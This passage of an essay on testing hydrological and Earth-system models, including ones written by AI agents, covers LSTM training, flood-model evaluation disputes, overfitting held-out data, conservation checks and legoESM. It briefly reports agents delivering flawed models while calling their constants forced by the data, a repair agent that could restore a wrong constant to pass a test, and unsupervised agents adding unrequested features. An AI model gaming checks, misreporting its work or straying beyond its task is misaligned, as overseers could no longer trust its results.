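Holding data back also leaves the modeller with less to calibrate on. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, found that calibrating on the full record gave more robust models than splitting it. A modeller can run the split-sample test first and then recalibrate on the full record, but the final parameters are then untested.

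### Why learned models need many rivers

Process-based models usually lose accuracy when a modeller calibrates them for many basins at once, but LSTMs gain accuracy when trained on many basins. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. They trained a separate set of networks for each of 531 US basins, then trained networks on all the basins together. The networks trained on all the basins scored higher on held-out years. Accuracy was still rising at 531 basins, so the researchers suspect that 531 is too few.

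Part of the reason is arithmetic. The usual LSTM computes flow as a weighted sum of the numbers in its memory, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The largest flow it can ever produce is therefore roughly

$$Q_{\max} = \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ are the weights in that sum. With weights of 3, −2 and 5, the limit is 10, however much rain falls. Training on rivers with bigger floods pushes the weights up and raises the limit. In the test years, more than 6,000 observed daily flows were above the limits of the single-basin networks, against 10 for the network trained on all the basins. An LSTM trained only on the levee basin would be a poor choice for a flood larger than any in its record.

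Kratzert and colleagues also surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 and found that 122 had trained on single catchments. Many of these papers report that some modification improves the LSTM, but a badly trained network is easy to beat. An agent that takes its methods from published papers could well copy the mistake.

### Learned models in a warmer climate

In the January 2026 issue of the *Journal of Hydrology*, Sandeep Poudel, Scott Steinschneider and colleagues at Cornell University examined how far planners should trust models in a future unlike the conditions they were validated on, and which models best suit long-term planning. ENN's *AI Improves Flood Projections Under Climate Change* presents the result as good news for AI. The same group's earlier findings were more mixed. In *Assessing the physical realism of deep learning hydrologic model projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2022)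 found that an LSTM trained on 15 basins could produce misleading increases in yearly runoff under strong warming. An LSTM trained on more than 500 basins gave mostly realistic projections, though runoff still rose in glacial areas.

Projections of future warming can't be checked against observations, but Central Europe has already warmed enough to test how models perform in a warmer climate. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest of the Klemeš tests there, using cold and warm years in place of wet and dry ones. They trained on 1960–1990 and tested on 2000–2023, when the median catchment was 1.4 °C warmer. They also split their 918 catchments into five groups and tested each group with networks trained on the other four. The process-based model was HBV, which hydrologists have used for decades. In the hybrid, an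 LSTM sets HBV's parameters.

| Model | Median NSE, 1960–1990 | Median NSE, 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, without the basin's own gauge | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hybrid, without the basin's own gauge | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| HBV with parameters from ten similar basins | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| HBV calibrated on the basin's own gauge | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The LSTM scored higher in basins where it had no gauge data than HBV did with gauge data. But that lead depends on the measure used. The two were nearly equal in the cold period on another common measure, the Kling-Gupta efficiency, at 0.76 and 0.75.

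Climate planners mostly want to know how much the flow will change, and the models rank differently on that than on NSE. Observed mean flow was 4.6% to 9.4% lower than in the cold period, depending on whether one takes all the warm years or only the five warmest. The LSTM had the best NSE but exaggerated the effect of warming, simulating falls of 8.5% to 12.6%. The hybrid and HBV agreed well with the observed change.

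The hybrid had some advantage because the researchers let its LSTM set new parameters for the warm period. All three models lost accuracy in snowy catchments. They also underestimated flow on the highest-flow days, and the LSTM's shortfall grew from 8.2% in the cold period to 13.7% in the warm one. For a levee, underestimating high flows is more worrying than overestimating them. The basin may also warm by much more than 1.4 °C by 2100.

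### Good scores for bad reasons

A model can pass a held-out test for a bad reason if that reason also holds in the held-out data. In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) looked for such reasons in an LSTM that had predicted flow well in 672 catchments in the US and Canada. They define functional realism as how closely a model's inner workings match defensible mechanisms of river flow.

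Their method isolates how a short pulse in one input changes the simulated flow over the following days. Hydrologists call the resulting curve an impulse response function. The inputs are rain, temperature and potential evaporation, which is the water the air could take up if the ground were wet. The researchers let the function vary with time and pulse size, since a wet basin reacts to rain differently from a dry one.

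In more than 70% of the rain-fed catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow, even without rain. A hydrologist would expect flow to fall, because warmth dries the soil. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often used potential evaporation instead of temperature as the driver of snowmelt. The researchers suggest several causes, including seasonal patterns that link warmth with high flow for other reasons, and training on a mixture of snowy and rainy basins. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, their full paper in *Water Resources Research*, concludes that learning from correlations can make forecasts less robust in extreme weather and a changing climate.

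The finding is probably less damaging for everyday forecasts than it sounds. Temperature and potential evaporation nearly always rise together, so a pulse in only one of them rarely happens in real weather. A network could split their joint effect strangely between the two inputs and still predict real days correctly. We also can't tell from the fault which way the model will err over decades. Bohl and colleagues' LSTM predicted that rivers would shrink too much in a warmer climate, although we might expect a network that turns warmth into extra flow to err the other way.

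Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes bringing observations back into this kind of test by estimating how the real river responds to rain, at different intensities and degrees of wetness, and comparing this with the same estimates from the model's output. The comparison uses the same gauge record as the NSE, but an error in one kind of response can't be hidden by averaging over all days.

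### The dispute over Google's flood model

Two groups can score a model differently against the same observations and reach opposite verdicts. In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues published the first version of Google's global flood model in *Nature*. PreventionWeb's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle* summarised the model as at least as accurate as current leading methods and potentially able to give earlier warnings. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation with Google's published code and simulations. They reported in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* that more than 90% of the model's warnings were false and that it missed more than 90% of floods. Razavi also co-wrote the functional realism study.

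Both groups define a flood by its return period. A river reaches a 10-year flood once every ten years on average. Nearing and colleagues calculated this threshold separately for the observed flows and the model's simulated flows. They counted a hit if each series crossed its own threshold within two days of the other. Li and colleagues required the simulated flow to cross the observed threshold on the same day as the observed flow.

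Suppose a river's observed 10-year threshold is 500 cubic metres per second. The model tends to run low, so its own threshold is 400.

| Observed peak | Simulated peak | Nearing and colleagues' rule | Li and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 on Tuesday | 420 on Tuesday | Hit | Miss |
| 520 on Tuesday | 510 on Wednesday | Hit | Miss on Tuesday, false alarm on Wednesday |
| 450 on Tuesday | 450 on Tuesday | False alarm | Correctly no flood |

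The original rule marks the perfect simulation in the last row as an error, and the stricter rule marks the rather good simulation in the second row as two errors.

Li and colleagues calculated the error rates under both rules for nowcasts, which are estimates of today's flow. They pooled all 5,065 basins because big floods are rare.

| Flood size | Floods missed, original rule | Warnings that were false, original rule | Floods missed, stricter rule | Warnings that were false, stricter rule |
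|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

The 90% figure therefore depends on the critics' definition, but their case doesn't, because the model missed two-thirds of 10-year floods even under the rule its developers chose. The 100-year figures are less reliable, since only about 260 of the basins had such a flood on record. Under the stricter rule, the model also issued several times as many 100-year warnings as there were floods. Pooling may explain this if the model's predictions are far too high in some basins and those basins produce most of the false alarms.

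The right threshold depends on how people use the forecast. On a river with no gauge, a forecaster has only the model's own history to compare with, and a warning that today's flow is the highest in ten simulated years can be useful even if the model always runs low. Li and colleagues accept that simulated thresholds have legitimate uses, but they object to using them as evidence about real floods at places with gauges, since good results there are the only empirical grounds for trusting the model elsewhere. For an engineer who needs to know whether the water will top a levee built for 500 cubic metres per second, the critics are right. Neither timing rule looks ideal. Two days is generous for an estimate of today's flow, but a same-day rule applied to daily data penalises the model when a flood peaks just after midnight.

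Li and colleagues also address the argument that floods rarer than the 10-year kind matter less because aid agencies act at lower thresholds. They note that Zambia's protocol uses a 20-year threshold, and that after a warning goes out, rescuers need to know how big the flood will be. They also object to using GloFAS, an existing global flood forecasting system, as the main comparison. Google's model beat GloFAS under both rules, but national agencies often use locally calibrated models that are better than GloFAS. Nearing and colleagues commented on a draft of the critique, which Li and colleagues say improved its balance. The figures describe the 2024 model, and Flood Hub has since moved to the version that Cohen and colleagues tested.

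### When the observations are wrong

Both groups treated the gauge records as correct. In *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, Beven (2026) thinks hydrologists do this far too readily. Some errors in the data are epistemic, meaning they come from lack of knowledge, and they don't average out over a long record as random noise would. The clearest cases are storms in which more water appears to run off than fell as rain.

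Suppose the rain gauge in the levee basin records 20 mm from a storm and the river carries away 24 mm. Unless stored water or snowmelt made up the difference, at least one of those figures is wrong. The heaviest rain may have missed the gauge, or the conversion from water level to flow may fail when the river overflows its banks. A process-based model that conserves water will simulate at most 20 mm of flow plus whatever was already stored, so it will score worse for falling short of the recorded 24 mm.

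An LSTM doesn't have to conserve water. If the gauge always misses a sixth of the rain, the network can learn to produce more flow than the recorded rain would allow. Its held-out score will improve too, because the gauge missed the same share of rain in the held-out years. Beven suspects that this kind of compensation explains some of the success of deep learning, and doubts that the best-scoring network has escaped equifinality.

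Kratzert and colleagues, who include Nearing, judge models by how well they predict. They write that every attempt they know of to add physics to a properly trained LSTM for river flow has made it less accurate. In other work, Nearing, Kratzert, Ullrich and colleagues tested whether errors in rain and flow data explain why deep learning does better than models that conserve water. They found that forcing a model to balance its water appears to reduce its accuracy. This supports Beven's account of what the networks are doing, though how much of the LSTM's lead it explains is a separate question.

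The disagreement is mainly about whether the compensation matters. Beven accepts that it doesn't for short-range flood forecasting, where the same gauges will make the same errors next week. It matters when conditions change, because the compensation can then fail, as in the bucket model after a change of rain gauge. Beven has the stronger argument here, and the levee is a case of changed conditions. Beven advises searching the data for impossible events before any modelling, and studying the basins where even the LSTM fails, which most papers pass over. The search should come first because a modeller who deletes awkward storms after seeing the model fail on them is fitting the data to the model.

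### How a held-out set wears out

Suppose an agent writes 500 versions of a model, and that all of them would have an NSE of 0.70 over a very long record. On a short validation record, luck moves each score up or down by about 0.02. The best of 10 versions will then score about 0.73 on average, and the best of 500 about 0.76. On new years the winner will drop back to 0.70. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average inflation from picking the best of $N$ versions is at most

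$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

which is 0.07 for 500 versions and only 0.09 for 50,000. That is mildly reassuring, but the formula assumes that the agent writes all the versions without looking at the scores. An agent that reads each score before writing the next version can fit the validation data much faster.

In *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Sierra Nevada Watersheds with Agentic AI*, Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider (2026) ran a search of this kind. They aimed to forecast the monthly flow of 23 rivers up to six months ahead and to beat Bulletin 120, California's official forecast. One agent found datasets, read the literature and drafted models. A second system, the Empirical Research Assistant, then repeatedly rewrote each draft's code in a 500-node search, building on the versions that scored well.

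The researchers fixed the task, the rivers, the test years and the scoring formula themselves. They also supplied a data loader designed to stop information from the future leaking into the forecasts, and rules such as that predicted flow can't be negative. The search could use data from 1981 to 2020, and it scored each version on three validation periods: 2011–2014, 2016–2017 and 2019–2020. The quantity it minimised was

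$$\bar{L} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_L$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the mean error over the three periods and $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the error between them. A version with errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would beat one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, although their means are equal. This makes it harder for a version to win through luck in a single period.

The researchers still used the validation years heavily, running a search for each design, examining the winners and sending improved designs back for another round. They used their own judgement to reject some graph neural networks that had good overall validation scores but overfitted at certain lead times. The automatic score alone would not have ruled these out.

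The researchers kept 2021 to 2025 out of the search, then used those years to compare the agent-built model with Bulletin 120 on forecasts of total April–July flow for the 15 rivers where the Bulletin publishes a range. The model's error was 29% lower than the Bulletin's for forecasts issued in February and 11% lower for those issued in March. By April the two were close, and the Bulletin was better in the southern Kern, Kaweah and Kings basins. This is good evidence that the search found something real, but five springs are a small sample. Neighbouring rivers share their weather, so 15 rivers over five years provide far fewer than 75 independent tests. In 2023, which had the largest April snowpack since 1952, the model's long-range forecasts were much too low.

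The test years may also have influenced the design indirectly. The scoring formula gives April forecasts the most weight, which Lopez-Gomez and colleagues justify by saying that their model's lead over Bulletin 120 is smallest in April. They show that lead only for the test years, 2021–2025. They may have seen the same pattern in earlier years, but if they took it from the test results, those results helped shape the score that guided the search. The agent also took a key part of the design, decision trees that predict a range of outcomes, from leading entries in a public forecasting competition. If the competition scored its entries on any year after 2020, that year also helped select the design.

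The "ground truth" in this study is itself an estimate. Full natural flow is the flow the river would have had without dams and diversions. Nobody can observe it, so the state calculates it, and the test measures how well the model predicts that calculation.

A withheld period can also become a weaker test when a whole field reuses it. Kratzert and colleagues tested on the same 531 US basins that Fang and colleagues' agent used, and both took 1989–1999 as the test period. Years of papers report which designs do well on those basins, and language models learn from papers. An agent can therefore use only its own training and validation years and still start from designs that other people selected with the test data. Forecasting a year that has not happened yet avoids this problem. For the Sierra Nevada model, that would mean freezing the code and scoring its forecasts for the spring of 2027.

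## What can be checked without observations?

Freezing the code and waiting for spring would work for the Sierra Nevada forecasts, but the levee authority can't wait until 2100. It can run other tests now that need no river data because they compare the program with physics, mathematics or another program. Repeating these tests also does little harm, because a program that loses water will lose it on every run, whereas an agent that tries 500 versions may match a short validation record by luck.

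### Testing a bucket that drains

Suppose an agent extends the bucket model of the invented basin so that the soil also releases water slowly to the river, in proportion to the amount it holds:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -kS$$

where $S$ is the water in the soil and $k$ is 0.1 per day.

The simplest check is to add up the water. Over any run, rain must equal evaporation plus river flow plus the change in storage. If the program sends drained water to the river but never subtracts it from the soil, then in a dry week the river flows while the store stays at 100 mm, and the totals don't match. A model can pass this check and still send water to the wrong place. Models A and B both balance, although one has no deep leakage and the other has 150 mm a year. Some climate models also include a "fixer", a routine that corrects the global total at each step, so the total balances even if individual grid cells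 are wrong. A model that fails the check may still make good short-range forecasts, as LSTMs show.

Checking units also catches conversion mistakes. In the earlier storm, 17 mm spilled over 100 square kilometres, which is 1.7 million cubic metres, or about 20 cubic metres per second over a day. A program that divides by the seconds in an hour instead of a day gives 472. The water balance won't reveal this error because it is calculated in millimetres, before the conversion. Software that carries units through every calculation will catch it, but will miss mistakes in numbers that have no units, such as a runoff share of 0.3 that should be 0.03.

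The draining equation has an exact solution, $S = S_0 e^{-kt}$, so with $k = 0.10$ per day, a soil that starts with 100 mm holds 36.79 mm after ten days without rain or evaporation. A program approximates this solution in steps, each time removing $k$ times the step length times the current storage. Suppose one version of the program is correct and another uses 0.11 for $k$ instead of 0.10.

| Time step | Correct program (mm after ten days) | Program with the wrong constant |
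|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 34.87 | 31.18 |
| Half a day | 35.85 | 32.26 |
| A quarter of a day | 36.32 | 32.78 |
| Limit as the step shrinks | 36.79 | 33.29 |

The correct program's error roughly halves each time the step halves, as theory predicts for this simple method. If the error shrank more slowly, that would suggest a fault in how the program takes its steps. But the faulty program converges just as regularly to a wrong answer, and its water balances too, so only comparing it with the exact solution reveals the fault. Refining a spatial grid works the same way and has the same limit. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes such checks as complementary.

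Exact solutions exist only for simple cases, so modellers also test a program under extreme conditions. If the rain stops for good, the river must eventually dry up. If the soil's capacity is zero, the flow must equal rain minus evaporation. These limiting cases catch mistakes that don't show up in ordinary years, such as letting evaporation continue from an empty bucket until its storage goes negative. In a wet basin, the gauge record might never include a drought long enough to reveal that mistake. Limiting cases don't test how the program behaves between the limits.

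A modeller can also change one input and check whether the output moves in the expected direction. More rain shouldn't reduce river flow, and warming alone shouldn't increase it in a rain-fed basin. The LSTM of Bayati and colleagues failed the warming test in most rain-fed catchments. These tests don't check the size of the change. Models A and B both predict more river flow after the forest is removed, one by 200 mm and the other by 150 mm. The expected direction is also a hypothesis. Below a glacier, warming may increase flow for decades, so rejecting every model that predicts an increase could rule out a correct one.

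Software can now run many of these checks automatically. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that tests whether a problem has a single stable solution, whether the program converges to it and how large the remaining error can be. Across 134 cases in 12 scientific fields, these checks cut the share of silent failures, runs that finish normally with a wrong answer, from 42% to 1.5%. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) check the equations without running the simulation. They use MOOSE, a simulation package in which each block of the input adds a known term to the equations, so their checker can work out the equations from the input and compare them with the intended ones. It accepted all 962 rewrites that preserved the physics. Of 1,313 changes that altered the physics,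 it flagged 1,286 and accepted none.

Somebody still has to state the intended equations. Song and colleagues found that when a language model inferred them from the request, the checker could carry the model's misinterpretations into the repaired code. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) also describes a problem with relying on the request. Agents can already write conservation checks and revise their code until it passes, but a request in ordinary language, such as "Model this basin", leaves choices open, and different choices lead to models that are physically valid but scientifically different.

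*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, is fairly optimistic about such checks. It describes simulators and conservation laws as objective signals that are hard to fake without solving the problem, but acknowledges that a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number. One agent's model of an electric motor shows how serious this limitation is.

### A motor that creates energy

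Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, treated agents the way an engineering firm treats an outside supplier. The client gives the supplier a description of a device and some measurements, the supplier returns a model, and the client decides whether to accept it. The agents wrote their models in Modelica, a language engineers use to model devices from library components such as springs, resistors and gears.

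The five devices were a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, a small motor with a flywheel, a battery-powered drive train and a real switching magnet. For the first four, the researchers simulated the measurements from a hidden reference model and added noise of a stated size. Each agent had a simulator, wrote its own calibration program and got one attempt. The researchers then graded each model in separate layers.

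| Layer | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conformance | The model runs, and its physics uses only permitted library components |
| Parameters | The fitted values lie close to the known ones |
| Behaviour | The error in every fitting and validation experiment is at most √2 times the sensor noise |
| Physical invariant | The mechanical power out of the motor's coupling equals the electrical power in, within 1% |
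| Reading | An expert judges whether someone could adapt the model to a changed device |

The factor of √2 in the threshold allows the model's own error to be as large as the noise, because noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and a model error of $b$ give an expected squared mismatch of $\sigma^2 + b^2$. A run counted as solved if it passed conformance and behaviour. The researchers added the invariant only after one delivery made them suspicious, then applied it to every model with a motor. For the magnet, which has no reference model, they replaced the error threshold with nine features of its switching, such as how fast it closes.

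The comparison covered sixteen configurations, each a language model with its harness (the tools and written instructions around it). Seven never matched any device's data to within the threshold and were dropped. The other nine made 138 graded runs on the simulated devices and solved the device in 80 of them. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved all four devices every time, though with only three to five attempts at each.

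Of the 58 failed runs, 39 missed the threshold on the data the agent had used for fitting. Another 11 failed conformance, 6 fitted their own data but failed the validation experiment, and 2 left the calibrated values out of the delivered file. In 37 of the 39, the errors the agent reported were too large. In 23, the agent reported a mismatch or a limitation of the model but delivered the model anyway. The task had stated the noise but not the threshold, which partly excuses the agent. When the researchers repeated three of the worst cases with the threshold written into the task, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of 9 without it.

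Sixteen of the 39 went wrong in the same way. The agents had only samples of the applied force and joined them with straight lines, which turned each sudden push into a ramp. Calibration then compensated with a mass that was about 1% too low on one device and 2.5% on another, much as the bucket's capacity compensated for a faulty rain gauge. Models from several companies produced nearly the same wrong values.

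The drive train shows equifinality under laboratory conditions. The 22 successful models used at least eight different assemblies of components. Many of these differ only in how the library divides up the same physics, but the models also use two different friction laws, one in which friction grows with speed and one in which it is constant. The speed stayed within 15% of its mean, so the two laws gave almost the same output and both passed. A formal likelihood would have separated them easily, because their fits differed by about 300 in $\chi^2$, the sum of squared errors in units of the noise. That difference makes the likelihood of the correct law around $10^{65}$ times higher. This calculation is valid here because the researchers generated the noise themselves and knew it was independent, which nobody knows for a river.

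One model of the drive train fitted every experiment in its task to within 1.03 times the noise and also met the threshold on five experiments that no agent had seen. Over twenty seconds, it took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy but put out 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy.

To see how, consider the coupling inside the motor, where electrical power becomes mechanical power. A motor turning at speed $\omega$ produces a voltage that opposes the battery, the back-EMF, and a current $i$ produces a torque $\tau$:

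$$v = k_e\,\omega, \qquad \tau = k_t\, i$$

Power is voltage times current on the electrical side and torque times speed on the mechanical side, so

$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}}{P_{\text{in}}} = \frac{\tau\,\omega}{v\,i} = \frac{k_t\, i\,\omega}{k_e\,\omega\, i} = \frac{k_t}{k_e}$$

The coupling neither stores nor loses energy, because separate components model the losses from resistance and friction. The ratio $k_t/k_e$ must therefore equal 1, and the standard library component uses a single constant for both equations. This agent built the coupling from separate parts and fitted the constants separately, which gave $k_e = 0.614$ and $k_t = 1.158$, a ratio of about 1.89.

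The measurements couldn't expose this. The current obeys

$$L\frac{di}{dt} = U - Ri - k_e\,\omega$$

where $U$ is the battery voltage, $R$ the resistance and $L$ the inductance. Multiply $U$, $R$, $L$ and $k_e$ by the same number and it cancels. The current stays the same, so the torque and the speed do too, and current and speed were all that the sensors recorded. The agent's voltage, resistance and inductance were all about 1.87 times too low. A voltmeter on the battery would have revealed the error, but any amount of extra data on current and speed would not. A power balance reveals it in one simulation.

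The agent reported the two constants and described them as forced by the data. The model also failed conformance because of an unrelated problem in its battery, but it would have counted as solved if that part had been rebuilt from a permitted component. Of the 68 models with a motor, only this one failed the power balance, so the evidence for the check's value is a single case. Sixty-four used the library component, which conserves energy automatically, and the other three rebuilt the coupling with a single constant. The power balance also can't distinguish between the two friction laws, since both conserve energy.

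### Why a study of motors matters for river basins

Frochte and Schmidt tested no thermal systems, fluid systems or landscapes, so their failure rates are probably a poor guide to environmental models. The result about energy still carries over because it depends on algebra. It can occur wherever one physical quantity appears in two equations, an agent fits it separately in each, and an unmeasured parameter compensates for the difference.

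Evaporation both removes water from the soil and cools the surface, using about 2.45 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of water, which is one millimetre over a square metre. Suppose an agent writes a land model with separate fitted coefficients for the water loss and the cooling. The model could remove 500 mm of water a year while using only the heat needed to evaporate 300 mm, leaving a yearly average of about 16 watts per square metre unaccounted for. If nobody has measured the heat that passes from the ground to the air, calibration could hide the error in the model's estimate of that heat, and the model would still match both river flow and surface temperature.

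Devices are also an easier case than environmental systems, because the researchers knew the laws and the size of the noise and could repeat experiments. If behaviour alone was not enough to certify a model of a motor, it is unlikely to be enough for a model of a river basin.

A model's structure matters most when conditions change, which is the problem the levee authority faces. For two of the devices, the researchers raised one parameter, such as the mass, by 50% in both the device and the delivered models. All 39 models that had passed on behaviour still met the threshold. Purely statistical fits, which had no such parameter to raise, missed it by a factor of about a hundred or more. For the sled, where the measurements had not determined the friction law, only 6 of 19 models still passed. Physical structure therefore helps under changed conditions to the extent that the evidence has established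 it.

An expert's reading can supply some of that evidence. The builder of the magnet read seven of the models without knowing which language model had written each. Two reproduced the switching equally well. One had parts with dimensions close to those of the real magnet, and the builder would adapt it to a new design. The other had fitted lengths and areas that matched no part of the device, and the builder would have to refit it for a new design. A hydrologist could check an agent's basin model in the same way. If the fitted soil capacity doesn't correspond to anything in the ground, nobody can say how it should change if the forest is lost.

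### Agreement with an older program

Where people have used a program for decades, its output can replace observations in the test. Lahlou and colleagues' translated canopy model is a careful example. The testing agent required each module's outputs to match the original Fortran code's to one part in 10,000, and a module passed if its error on held-out inputs was below 1%. Some routines cannot run without the rest of the model, so the agents could test them only in the assembled program. Assembling it exposed errors that the module tests had missed, because some modules used different shapes for the tables of numbers they exchanged and numbered the entries differently.

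The comparison of the full models covers one walnut orchard for 31 days in May 2007, or 1,488 half-hourly steps. Code for winter or other conditions that did not occur in the orchard that month could differ from the Fortran without affecting the result.

Matching outputs also left the derivatives untested, and derivatives were the reason for the translation. Calibration uses them to decide which way to move each parameter. The agents had to fix 48 faults before the derivatives were right. Seventeen of these made the program return "not a number", which is at least conspicuous. Nine gave a derivative that was wrong or zero. A false zero is worse, because calibration will leave that parameter where it started, as if the data had nothing to say about it. To find such faults, the agents moved a parameter $\theta$ slightly up and down and compared the derivative with

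$$\frac{f(\theta + h) - f(\theta - h)}{2h}$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $h$ is the small change. They required agreement within 1%, and the final errors were below 0.01%. The agents fixed 81% of the faults on their first attempt and needed human direction for the rest. People spent an estimated 10 to 15 hours on oversight in this phase.

A larger model can't be expected to match the original at every step, because tiny rounding differences grow. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how an agent under expert direction translated FESOM2, a global ocean and sea-ice model, from Fortran into C and then C++. The C version was tested on whether its statistics over five simulated years matched those of the Fortran version. Typical differences were 0.006 °C in sea-surface temperature and 0.002 units in salinity. This is strong evidence of a faithful copy on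 that timescale, but a small difference in a slow process, such as deep-ocean circulation, could take centuries to show.

A faithful copy keeps the original's mistakes, and a correction can even fail a test of agreement with the original. Suppose the old program contains a wrong constant and an agent writes the correct one. The outputs will differ, the test will fail, and a repair agent told to make the test pass will restore the wrong constant. To avoid this, a person has to look at the disagreements and be willing to conclude that the old program is wrong.

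### An Earth system model written by agents

legoESM combines nearly all of these checks. It simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and agents wrote most of its roughly 620,000 lines of model code over nine months. According to *legoESM*, the scientists first wrote a contract that fixed the conserved quantities, the units, the sign conventions and the standard each component had to meet. Automatic tests enforced parts of it whenever the code changed. For example, physical constants could come only from one central list, and a request for an unknown option had to raise an error instead of quietly selecting a default. A further test confirmed that each of these safeguards could actually fail.

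Claude, made by Anthropic, wrote most of the code, and an agent based on OpenAI's Codex reviewed every substantial change. The review often found subtle errors, but it is weaker evidence if the two companies' models make the same mistakes. Agents also wrote about 824,000 lines of unit tests, which check small pieces of code. The tests are longer than the model itself. If an agent misunderstands a process, it can make the same error in both the code and its test, and the test will pass. The contract and the published test problems provide some protection because people wrote them independently of the code.

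The agents then tested cases with known answers. They checked that friction damped ocean currents at the theoretical rate, that the effect of the Earth's rotation had the right size and sign, and that errors shrank at the expected rate as the grid became finer. They also ran the same flow problems on four kinds of global grid and got nearly the same result on each.

On a grid that wraps six square faces around the globe, false patterns appeared along the edges of the faces, but the usual error scores did not reveal them. The patterns were visible only on maps of the north–south wind. Agents struggled to remove them even with the original code to copy from, and succeeded only with a newer generation of models. The project now requires visual comparison as well as error scores to check for this kind of fault.

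The scientists found other faults using reference codes, but only after they began comparing the budget of each process over whole regions. The ocean model's calculations matched an established model's to three or four digits almost everywhere, but they were badly wrong in a few cells beside underwater ridges. Those cells help set the strength of the current around Antarctica. The regional budgets revealed this error and also showed that the model omitted the fresh water that rivers carry into the sea.

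The finished ocean model agrees well with NEMO, a widely used ocean model. In a simplified basin, their surface temperatures differed by 0.005 °C after 360 days. In realistic global runs, the average difference at each latitude stayed within about 0.3 °C between 60° south and 60° north, but reached 0.9 °C near Antarctica. Runs on two different grids agreed with each other much better than either did with NEMO, so the remaining difference probably comes from the equations and settings rather than the grid.

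The atmosphere and land did worse when the researchers compared them with observations and with estimates derived from them:

| Quantity | legoESM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Global air temperature near the surface, December 2001 | 2.5 °C too cold | Observations |
| Global rain and snow, December 2001 (mm per day) | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Sunlight reflected to space, December 2001 (watts per square metre) | 90.7 | 108.8 |
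| Carbon taken up by plants (billion tonnes per year) | 199 | 120–146 |

These figures come from an uncalibrated atmosphere model, and the researchers expect calibration to reduce them. Still, the code had passed its conservation, convergence and unit tests, and only observations showed that the simulated planet was too cold and too dark.

The researchers write that the agents quickly produced good code but also "hallucinations, which were at times subtle". They found that unsupervised agents added features nobody wanted and strayed from the goal. People decided which processes to include and which reference to trust.

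One of legoESM's tests addresses a climate that nobody has observed. The researchers ran ten schemes for representing tropical storm clouds over seas at 22, 27 and 32 °C and scored the results against much more detailed simulations of the same conditions. Three of the schemes became markedly worse as the sea warmed, even after calibration, while another improved. A levee authority could use the same method, with a detailed simulation of a warmer basin in place of the missing gauge record. However, the detailed simulations in legoESM share their code for radiation and for the formation of cloud droplets and rain with the schemes being tested, so a mistake in that code could affect both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed.

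## How good must a model be, and who decides?

We can't say whether a model is good enough until someone has chosen a purpose and a standard. In legoESM's simulation of December 2001, the planet's near-surface air was 2.5 °C too cold. An error that large would spoil an estimate of spring snowmelt, but it would hardly matter to a researcher comparing ocean currents on two grids.

### One model, two decisions

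The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, calls a model adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a specified kind of situation are very likely to achieve that purpose. The specification covers the system the model represents, the user, the method, the background circumstances and the goal. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters want it to predict whether the sea will pass a dangerous height at certain places within 48 hours, in a climate like today's and with electricity to run their computers. A change in the method or the circumstances can make the model inadequate even if its equations stay the same. For instance, a simplification might amplify the errors from one way of estimating the starting conditions but do no harm with a better estimate.

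The bucket model of the levee basin can be good enough for flood warnings but not for drought planning. Suppose a campsite floods when the river reaches 15 cubic metres per second, and a forecaster uses the model to decide whether to evacuate it. Before the 30 mm storm, the model predicts 20. The river reaches 17, so the prediction is wrong by 3 but the decision to evacuate is right. The authority then uses the same model to decide how much water farmers can pump in August, when at least 0.2 cubic metres per second must stay in the river. The simplest bucket releases water only when it overflows, so it predicts no flow in a dry summer. The authority would ban pumping, even though the gauge reads 0.3 and the river could have supported some. This fault barely lowers the NSE, because 90 dry days with an error of 0.3 add 8.1 to the sum of squared errors, less than the 9 added by the single flood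 day.

A better flood-warning model could be even worse for the drought plan. Beven and Lane (2022), in *On (in)validating environmental models. 1. Principles for formulating a Turing-like Test*, point out that a model that predicts water levels and corrects itself against the gauge during a flood will generally predict peaks better than one that has to conserve water. But the first model has no water budget, so it can't predict the effects of pumping. Climate scientists also judge models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

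A model used to plan decades ahead needs indirect tests. Parker discusses a Dutch study in which researchers needed a model to rank water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They checked whether, for past years, the model correctly placed certain lakes above or below the levels at which serious damage begins. They asked experts and stakeholders whether its response to changes in the dikes was plausible. They also checked that it ran fast enough to explore many policies within a five-year programme, a test that a more accurate but slower model could have failed. Parker notes that the researchers did not explain why passing these tests was enough.

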